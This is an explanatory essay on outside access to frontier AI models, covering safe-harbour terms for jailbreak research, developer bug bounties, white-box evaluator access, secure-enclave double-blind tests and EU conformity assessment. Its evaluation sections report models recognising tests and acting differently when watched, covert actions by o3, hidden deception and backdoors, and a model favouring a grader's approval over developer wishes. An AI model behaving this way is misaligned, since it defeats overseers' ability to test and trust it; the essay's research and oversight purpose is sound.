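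OpenAI already takes a larger risk with some customers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets selected institutions use a less restricted version of its services for biology after OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls. If it can vet these laboratories, it can presumably vet researchers who only want to keep an ordinary account. But the institutions must already have service agreements with OpenAI, and checking a few institutions is far easier than checking every doctoral student who wants to test a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that these trade-offs needed more empirical study.

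### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne runs bug bounties and other flaw-reporting programmes for companies. On 20 January 2026 it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt alongside its existing one for ordinary software (HackerOne, 2026). The text and the guidance for companies are public.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* authorises conduct, as Longpre and colleagues had wanted. It doesn't require researchers to have an affiliation, apply or register in advance. The adopting company must own or control the AI system, and the researcher must report the work to the company while the programme is active.

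Good-faith testing must concern a possible flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome", a term broad enough to include a model's failure to refuse a request. The tester must try to avoid harming anyone, and the findings must serve "primarily" to promote the safety or security of the AI system or its users. Withholding findings until the company pays may count as bad faith, and so may copying the system to build a competing product.

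The condition about users could exclude useful research. A study of whether a hiring tool treats some job applicants unfairly would mainly protect the applicants, who don't use the tool. Southen's work on Midjourney mainly protected artists. A sympathetic company might count both as safety research, but a less sympathetic one could use the wording to argue that neither qualifies. The definition also offers little protection to competitors. An OpenAI engineer who tested Claude to improve GPT-5 would struggle to show that the findings served mainly to make Claude safer.

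An adopting company exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any relevant restriction in its terms of service or usage policy. For the refusal-rate test, this should remove both the ban on harmful requests and the ban on bypassing safeguards. The company also agrees not to take legal action over the research, including for bypassing technical protections, and not to report the researcher. The promise not to report goes beyond the 2024 draft. It presumably covers reports to the police, and it matters because a prosecutor may never learn of a test that the company doesn't report.

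If a third party sues, the company will state that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. The company doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer or cover damages, and its promise doesn't bind other companies. For example, if a retailer adopts the statement for a shopping assistant that runs on another developer's model, the retailer can promise not to sue, but the model's developer can still object to the same prompts.

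HackerOne's wording doesn't mention closing accounts, so a company could adopt it, waive its terms, and still suspend a tester whose traffic looked suspicious. The tester could argue that a suspension for authorised research defeats the purpose of the waiver, but the company has promised only not to take legal action. The wording would therefore protect the researcher in the refusal example from legal action but not from suspension, which is the more likely penalty. It also sets no date after which a researcher may publish.

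The public text doesn't specify who judges good faith either. In its guidance to companies, HackerOne writes that a company should not decide this alone, and that the two sides should look to accepted practice if they can't agree. A company must not withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement. These are good rules, but they would be more useful to a researcher in a dispute if they were in the promise itself.

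According to the guidance, adopting the safe harbour does not change a programme's scope. A company can therefore display HackerOne's badge for AI research while its programme still excludes jailbreaks.

### No large developer among the named adopters

HackerOne's launch statement and guidance name no AI developer that has adopted the safe harbour, though the launch statement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers. In the record of Anthropic's public bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026, the field for the AI safe harbour is empty. This is weak evidence by itself that Anthropic has not adopted it, because the field for the software safe harbour is empty too. The record of an older Anthropic programme, since closed, is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had switched on the software safe harbour there and the AI field was still empty.

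HackerOne offers its safe harbour for good-faith AI research to its own customers. OpenAI runs its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, but could copy the wording. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CyberScoop's request for comment for its article on the launch, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

Anthropic promises not to sue over research that is in good faith "in our sole determination", and it generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines. That discretion was the point that mattered most to Longpre and colleagues, and it had not changed by May 2026. The programme covers infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks or harmful content, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. The policy doesn't make clear whether someone who does so has any protection. Anthropic's guidelines also forbid researchers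 to keep any data they collect, which would be awkward for a refusal test.

OpenAI's position is better for testers but rather confusing. In a version of its bug bounty policy that predates its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI declares jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" and tells researchers to test only systems in scope, yet extends its safe harbour to research on "model issues". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on what they disclose, gave OpenAI credit for having a safe harbour but called its cover for model issues unclear.

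OpenAI's policy is more naturally read as protecting this research. The exclusion sets out which reports earn money and where to send the others, and a promise about model issues would be pointless if it covered none of them. The policy also takes precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict, which gives a tester a decent argument against the ban on bypassing safeguards. But a researcher planning to send 5,000 harmful prompts shouldn't have to work this out from two passages that seem to contradict each other.

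Both companies attach conditions to publication. OpenAI requires researchers to keep vulnerability details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose anything about a vulnerability, including its existence, until it gives written confirmation, and sets no target date. Anthropic describes this as coordinating the timing and says it fully supports the right to disclose. Even so, a researcher who wants the protection gives the company something close to the right to approve publication. Under the 2024 draft, the confidential period would normally end after an agreed time, whether or not the company was ready.

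### What the developers' programmes offer

Developers can reasonably reply that they already run programmes for outside researchers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a subsidy for researchers who use the API.

| Programme | Who can take part | Money | What it covers |
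|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Researchers with an institution; non-profits | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | Studies of responsible use, risks and social effects, on public models |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Rewards from $250 | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evaded account bans; no general jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biological-risk bounty | Applicants with relevant experience, under an NDA | $25,000 | One jailbreak that defeats GPT-5.5's safeguards on five set questions |
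| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Invited people and accepted applicants, under an NDA | Up to $35,000 | New jailbreaks that work across many harmful biology questions |
| Anthropic, security bounty | The public | Rewards for accepted reports | Flaws in infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks |
| Google, AI bounty | The public | Up to $20,000 | Harmful actions by AI systems, data leaks, theft of model parameters; no jailbreaks |

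Meta's programme was also narrow. In July 2025 it accepted only reports of privacy and security problems, such as attacks that extract training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers, *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

The bounties open to everyone exclude ordinary jailbreaks, and the ones that pay for jailbreaks require an application and an NDA. Neither kind suits an independent researcher who wants to attack a model's safeguards and publish the results. However, OpenAI (2026) occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, and may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

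These limits make some sense for a bounty. A company that pays for flaws wants ones its engineers can repair, and it can't pay everyone who gets a rude reply from a chatbot. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. It gives robust systems as the most likely explanation, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, and that OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why. A safe harbour costs a developer much less than a bounty, so it could cover far more kinds of test.

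The Researcher Access Program helps with a different problem, the cost of testing. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. A $1,000 grant covers 5,000 prompts at 20 cents each, which is plenty for short questions but little for testing agents. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a single run with the 100-million-token budget that UK AISI used in its cyber tests would use up the whole grant. The credits also cover only models that any customer can use.

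OpenAI's other support for researchers doesn't fill the gap. Its 2026 safety fellowship provides a stipend and API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The company also commissions tests from a network of outside attackers, some of whom may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. In July 2026 OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) pointed out that the offer was aimed at mathematics and the sciences, and did nothing for researchers who study AI itself and want model weights and training data. A safe harbour wouldn't provide these either. Longpre and colleagues wrote that rigorous testing often needs deeper access, and saw protection from punishment as a precondition for it.

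### Claims that a developer cannot waive

A developer can give up only its own right to sue. A publisher whose articles appear in a researcher's transcripts can still bring a copyright claim, and a cloud company that resells the model can still close the researcher's account.

A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but it may still limit them. If the system's owner has declared in advance that the research is authorised, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Such a declaration is therefore more useful than a bare promise not to sue. The Department of Justice's policy against charging good-faith security researchers helps less because, as HackerOne's chief legal officer Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop, it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

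Copyright law has a similar gap. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the DMCA's protection for security research probably doesn't cover someone who breaks a digital lock to study other problems, such as bias. A developer can promise not to sue over its own locks, and that promise covers most tests of its own service.

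Some acts are offences even if the developer consents to them. In some countries, knowingly prompting a model for certain images can be a crime whatever the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues accept that a guaranteed exemption might need a statute. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case for protection to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet research on AI safety. The draft promises were also written around American law, so a tester elsewhere would still need advice on which local offences the developer's permission can excuse.

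## The case for deep access with evaluators free to report

A safe harbour protects people who test the product that every customer gets. Supporters of deep access think testers can learn too little about the underlying model from that product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information. A tester with only these can rarely find out how a developer ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

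The alternative is to give selected evaluators confidential access under contracts that give them control over their findings. They need that control because the public can't repeat a test that used secret material and has to rely on the evaluator's report. A report that the developer could edit is worth little more than the developer's own system card.

Anthropic has publicly accepted the argument for deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. By October 2026, it had begun giving METR access much like an employee's.

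### What each level of access can detect

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What an evaluator can detect |
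|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the chain of thought, helpful-only versions and control over the safety filters | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; statements about internal test results | Obvious weaknesses; whether a low score reflects refusal or inability |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also word probabilities, sampling settings and further training on the evaluator's own data | Also how the developer ran its tests and set up the model's tools | Rare or suppressed behaviour; a better upper limit on dangerous abilities |
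| AL3 | White-box: also activations, gradients and the safety filters themselves | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions and answers miss; errors in the developer's reported results |

At AL1 an evaluator can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, then rerun the refusal test. If the refusal rate falls from 98% to 80%, the filters were catching most of the harmful answers the model would otherwise have given.

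AL2 makes rare failures easier to detect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt once in 1,000 tries. A black-box tester would have to send that prompt about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word can estimate from a single reply how likely the model was to start complying. The estimate is imperfect because a model may start to comply and then refuse, but it takes far fewer prompts. Evaluators at this level can also train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

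At AL3, evaluators can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer. Software can use gradients to search for an attack instead of guessing. Evaluators can also look in the model's activations for signs of deception that don't appear in the answer. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, is very hard to find without this kind of access, even with the whole training set.

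When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model, so the evidence for AL3 came from models with public weights. That may soon change. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let the company Goodfire analyse its models' internals, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. OpenAI has already given outsiders some elements of AL2, including further training and word probabilities. But AL2 reveals secrets. Researchers showed in 2024 that word probabilities can be used to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

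### Models that recognise a test

When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5, the reasoning traces often suggested that the model suspected it was being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that such suspicion makes black-box results unreliable. AVERI is a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

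A model that recognises tests and is capable of deception could behave well until its release. Evaluators who can read its chain of thought will catch this only if the model writes down its suspicion. Anthropic found written signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test at a rate of 0.8%. When it examined the model's activations, it found unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5%. Using a later method that turns activations into written explanations, Anthropic found signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned a test.

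Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does, by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A customer can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning before the model continues.

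Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able, at least, to see a model's raw chain of thought and activations, train it further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can also suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested, and Apollo thinks evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it thinks evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This would be a large change from the Frontier Model Forum's advice to give evaluators the minimum information necessary.

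The o3 experiment is good evidence that an ordinary test can make a model look better behaved than it is. But one model's covert actions are not enough to support Apollo's conclusion that evaluators must always assume a material effect. Anthropic's own staff did the work on activations and published the results, so the figures show that white-box methods are useful, but not that outsiders would have found anything more. The case for outside access depends on whether the public should have to rely on a developer's word for such figures. Apollo also has an interest in outside access, since it carries out these tests.

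Apollo would also like outsiders to examine the training run, because it fears that deceptive behaviour may appear halfway through training and be hidden by the end. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes three tiers of such access. Evaluators would first test intermediate versions of the model, then inspect the training data and the model's training attempts, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs.

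In an experimental o3 training run without safety training, Apollo studied how often the model put a grader's approval ahead of the developer's wishes. In one scenario about breaking a promise, it did so 40% of the time at an earlier stage and 87% at a late one. This shows that behaviour can change a great deal during training, but the later version was worse, so a test at the end might have caught the problem. The main reason to examine a model during training is that bad behaviour may be hidden by the end, which this experiment doesn't show.

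### Less than a week

Evaluators need enough time to make use of deep access. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new ones, adapt their harness to the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. The work can also take longer than planned. Reuters reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating a security incident and needed six.

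Charnock and colleagues require 20 business days even for AL1, the lowest level, so the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't reach it. The paper also matches AL1 to what the EU code calls "best practice", meaning methods that developers already accept, but this match is generous to developers on time.

Developers can reasonably object that long evaluations delay a release, and also that they may keep changing the model, so after 20 days the version under test may differ too much from the one they release. Access to word probabilities can save some time because evaluators need fewer samples to get a precise result. Reviewing the training run would avoid most of the delay because evaluators could work while training continued.

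### Four levels of assurance

The access levels describe what an evaluator can see, while Brundage and colleagues ask how far others can rely on the evaluator's conclusions. They define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers models no more than a year behind the best. Both the verification and the assessment depend on deep, secure access to information that isn't public.

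An audit in this sense covers the company as well as the model. An evaluator might confirm that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, while an auditor would also look at how the company's staff use the model, how well the company guards the weights, and how its managers decide whether a model is safe enough.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
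- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either.

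An evaluator with AL3 access could still offer weak assurance, for instance if it had to take the developer's word that the model it tested was the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall found the same problem with public APIs.

Developers now grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues instead want terms that let the auditor choose its own measures and widen the scope if it finds something unexpected. The auditor would see the model, training records, computing budgets and records of decisions, and could interview staff. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. The auditor would also state the assumptions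 behind its findings, and the findings would lapse once an important assumption no longer held, such as when the developer replaced the model.

A well-drafted contract won't help much if the company can choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They leave open who should pay. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested pooling money from the industry, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits from several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

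*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which assess AI systems or want to. The authors have relevant expertise, but they also have an interest in a larger market for it. If AAL-1 is the best of current practice, nobody had carried out audits at the other three levels when the paper appeared.

### The evaluators' letter

In September 2026 the heads of several large developers called for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company's premises or systems. Evaluators and academics replied with a list of terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by October, according to Reuters. Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators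 on at least five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise. It lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its own staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and describe their access and the terms they work under. They can speak directly to the company's board. NDAs are narrow, and the company can request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
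- The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection against lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a bad report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including its systems, data, tools and offices, and can talk to staff in private. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

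The third condition lets developers redact an evaluator's report but gives them no right to approve it. The exception for intellectual property could be hard to apply. Anthropic calls information about computing power and training commercially sensitive, but Brundage and colleagues list both among the things an auditor should see. An evaluator who judged a model dangerous because of how the developer trained it might have to publish the conclusion without the reason. The signatories limit redactions to "critical" interests but don't say who decides which interests are critical.

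OpenAI's agreement with Apollo two months later partly addresses this problem. thezvi reports that Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers would then at least know how far they could rely on the published evidence.

Some conditions conflict in practice. Evaluators need to be free of significant business with the developers, but they also need enough money to keep several specialists inside each company, and that funding has to continue after an unfavourable report. Donations and government grants could cover this for a few organisations. Covering every frontier developer and every serious risk would probably take something like the pooled funding Brundage has suggested.

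The letter is not binding, but the signatories hope that standards and enforcement will follow, and they cite AEF-1, a set of minimum terms for outside evaluations, as a start. They also describe embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, who would not benefit from these five conditions.

### How METR deals with companies

METR's published policies show how one evaluator already tries to meet such conditions. METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models and is funded by donations, but it uses free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

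An evaluator with free access still depends on the developer, who can stop providing it. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three, done without any company's involvement, all cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose developers have published the weights of many of their models. METR can also test proprietary models after release without the developer's help, and occasionally evaluates models that way, but none of the independent evaluations on its list covers a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

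METR's proposals for future work depend even more on the companies. METR wants to study incidents inside a developer, whether training could be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, whether AI agents working inside the company could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. An outsider with an API account couldn't investigate any of these.

In its pilot assessment of early 2026, METR sent companies a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Good relations with the companies still mattered. METR gave them the option of leaving the exercise silently, and it admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Even an evaluator whose contract gives it the final say over its report can word its findings with future contracts in mind.

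### Whether depth leaks secrets

The obvious objection to deep access is that evaluators will leak what they learn. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to a rival, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Even an evaluator who steals no documents may find it hard to forget how one company trains its models when visiting the next.

The 17 February 2026 version of METR's published confidentiality rules sorts information into six levels, from public to known only within one project team. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers. They also keep the code for that evaluation in a private copy that other colleagues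 can't open.

Many of the rules concern small slips. Staff mustn't put sensitive details in calendar event titles, because screens outside meeting rooms may display them. They mustn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a few such answers would show which models it can access. METR also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

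This is a serious system, though most public information about it comes from METR itself. METR has passed a SOC 2 Type I examination, a common security check that assesses the design of a company's controls at one moment but doesn't test whether they work over time. Charnock and colleagues also consider leaks unlikely, but they mostly cite safeguards from other industries, where inspectors use temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file they open. They offer no record of how AI evaluators have behaved.

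Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators say in public. METR asks its staff to comment on AI companies only from public information, and to avoid sweeping statements such as that no lab is close to managing some task. This is sensible, because listeners could otherwise work out what METR had seen. But it means some of the best-informed outsiders have to speak more carefully than an independent researcher who has seen nothing confidential.

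The companies have discussed stricter measures, such as having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce leaks, but it would also shrink the pool of available evaluators in a field with few specialists. It would also make it harder for outside evaluators to build up expertise across several companies, which Apollo claims is one of their benefits.

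### Evaluators have secrets too

The secrets discussed so far belong to the developer. In a 2025 position paper that Charnock and colleagues cite, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued that effective outside evaluation needs mutual privacy, in which the evaluator can also hide its tests from the developer.

An evaluator who tests through an API sends the developer every prompt. If those prompts later enter the training data, even by accident, the next model may score well because it was trained on the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models that researchers examined, and a finding that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models. A developer can promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator cannot check.

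Governments have another reason for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information that the state won't want to hand to a company.

If the evaluator had the weights, it could run the tests on its own machines and keep the prompts to itself. But Trask and colleagues know of no case of a frontier developer giving an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of its weights for this purpose. Both sides therefore need somewhere to run the tests on the model without the developer seeing the prompts or the evaluator seeing the weights.

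A secure enclave is meant to be such a place. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the parties can compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to, a check called attestation.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial of the idea, in which UK AISI supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied a model. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code but not its questions. Trask and colleagues add that the model was GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and that the test used five rows of data. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but neither side risked a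 valuable secret.

### AVERI tests Gemini in an enclave

In the summer of 2026 AVERI and Google tried it with a real proprietary model, the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and secret prompts. The prompts came from a reserve held for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts.

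Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which OpenMined's PySyft software coordinates:

1. One party starts the enclave, in this case on Google's cloud. By design, that party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the agreed software.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its encrypted prompts and its own code.
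4. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. Either side may black out secret passages, but a separate tool checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, which then releases the results to whoever the two sides had agreed should receive them.

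AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method but no safety score.

| Material | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Prompts and answers | No, by design | Yes | No |
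| AVERI's report on the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Gemini depends on proprietary code that Google's engineers couldn't replace with open-source parts in the time they had, so nobody could check all of the code against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

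The last and most awkward gap is that an enclave protects its users only as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the party AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, half of whose 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, supports the weaker claim that Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them, and that AVERI couldn't fully check that it hadn't. This is still much better than a promise not to keep logs, and AVERI could rely on Google even less by running the test on another company's cloud.

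The enclave also gave AVERI secrecy, but only black-box access. Although the pilot didn't try this, both sides could in principle approve code that examined activations and released only a summary, which would address much of the worry about evaluators leaking secrets.

The pilot didn't test an evaluator's freedom to report either, since AVERI's findings went to Google in confidence. AVERI took no payment for the work, so money doesn't explain why the findings stayed private. The pilot was small and used a new method, so it may not have produced a score worth publishing. The two sides can program an enclave to release the result to the evaluator, the developer or both, but the evaluator still needs a contract that lets it tell anyone else.

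Trask and colleagues put the extra computing the technology needs at less than 5%, and attribute most of the effort to legal agreements and code review. The technology will be harder to use with larger models, because Flash Lite ran on a single chip and the biggest models need many chips working together.

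## The case for access set by law, as in conformity assessment

AVERI was able to test Gemini in an enclave because Google agreed to take part. Evaluators' contracts, bug bounties and safe harbours also depend on a developer's consent, and a developer with something to hide is the least likely to give it. Supporters of access set by law want a statute to set the terms, so that a developer can't refuse a test or end it after a bad result.

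Advocates of access set by law usually model it on conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that its product meets legal requirements. A company that wants to sell pacemakers in the European Union must first apply to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check such products. The maker gives the notified body access to its files. The notified body keeps what it reads confidential and issues a certificate if the product passes. Patients can find out that the pacemaker passed, but they don't see the assessment.

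A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that disclosure to authorities under a strict legal duty of secrecy protects trade secrets and still allows meaningful oversight. European competition law already works this way, sometimes through "confidentiality rings" that limit who may read a company's documents. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar design in the EU's AI rules, under which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences and the public gets, for example, a summary of the training content. This is a good answer to developers who say that outside scrutiny would hand their secrets to rivals, but it is less useful to researchers who want to check the assessor's work.

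### What a notified body may open

The EU's AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), extends conformity assessment to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as sorting job applicants or identifying people by their faces, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Where the Act calls for a notified body, the full procedure is the one on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page:

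1. The maker applies to a notified body of its choice. It hands over the system's technical documentation and a description of how it manages quality, and declares that it hasn't lodged the same application elsewhere.
2. The notified body examines the documents. It gets full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, but only where this is relevant and necessary for its task.
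3. It may ask the maker for more evidence or further tests. If the maker's own tests don't satisfy it, it carries out tests itself.
4. It can get access to the trained model, including the weights, only if it needs this to judge conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and makes a reasoned request. Trade-secret law still applies.
5. It issues a certificate, or refuses one and gives the maker detailed reasons.
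6. It then audits the maker periodically, with access to the premises where the maker develops and tests the system. It may also test the system again.

A notified body starts with the documents and may never access the model, whereas an evaluator such as Apollo Research starts with the model and asks for documents to help interpret the results. Annex VII also requires the notified body to show why it needs the model, which is the reverse of what Apollo proposes.

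Under the procedure, the notified body knows which model it is testing, which customers of a public API can't know. The certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, and the maker must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body can also enter the maker's premises.

How well this protects the public depends on how thoroughly the assessor checks. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV's inspectors reviewed the paperwork and gave notice of their visits. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to examine the devices themselves or to inspect without warning, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. The AI Act's third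 step is stronger because it lets the notified body run its own tests. But it applies only when the body is not satisfied with the maker's tests, and PIP's documents had looked satisfactory.

A notified body also checks a system against requirements set in advance. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An assessor given a 98% refusal rate would ask whether the maker had measured it properly and whether it was good enough for the system's intended purpose. The assessor would have little reason to look for abilities that nobody had mentioned, which is much of what METR and Apollo do.

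### Most makers assess themselves

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, biometrics is the only listed purpose that calls for outside assessment by a notified body. Makers of systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and the other listed uses assess their own compliance. The Act's drafters thought it appropriate to limit outside assessment at first, given the current experience of certifiers and the different nature of the risks. The Commission can extend it to other uses later.

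Even a maker of biometric systems may assess its own products instead of using a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It must use a notified body if no such standards exist and the Commission has issued no substitute. Outside assessment of face recognition may therefore become rarer as the standards improve.

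AI in regulated products follows the rules for those products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains AI. If the product's rules allow self-assessment against harmonised standards, the manufacturer can keep that option by also applying standards that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already certify such products may assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

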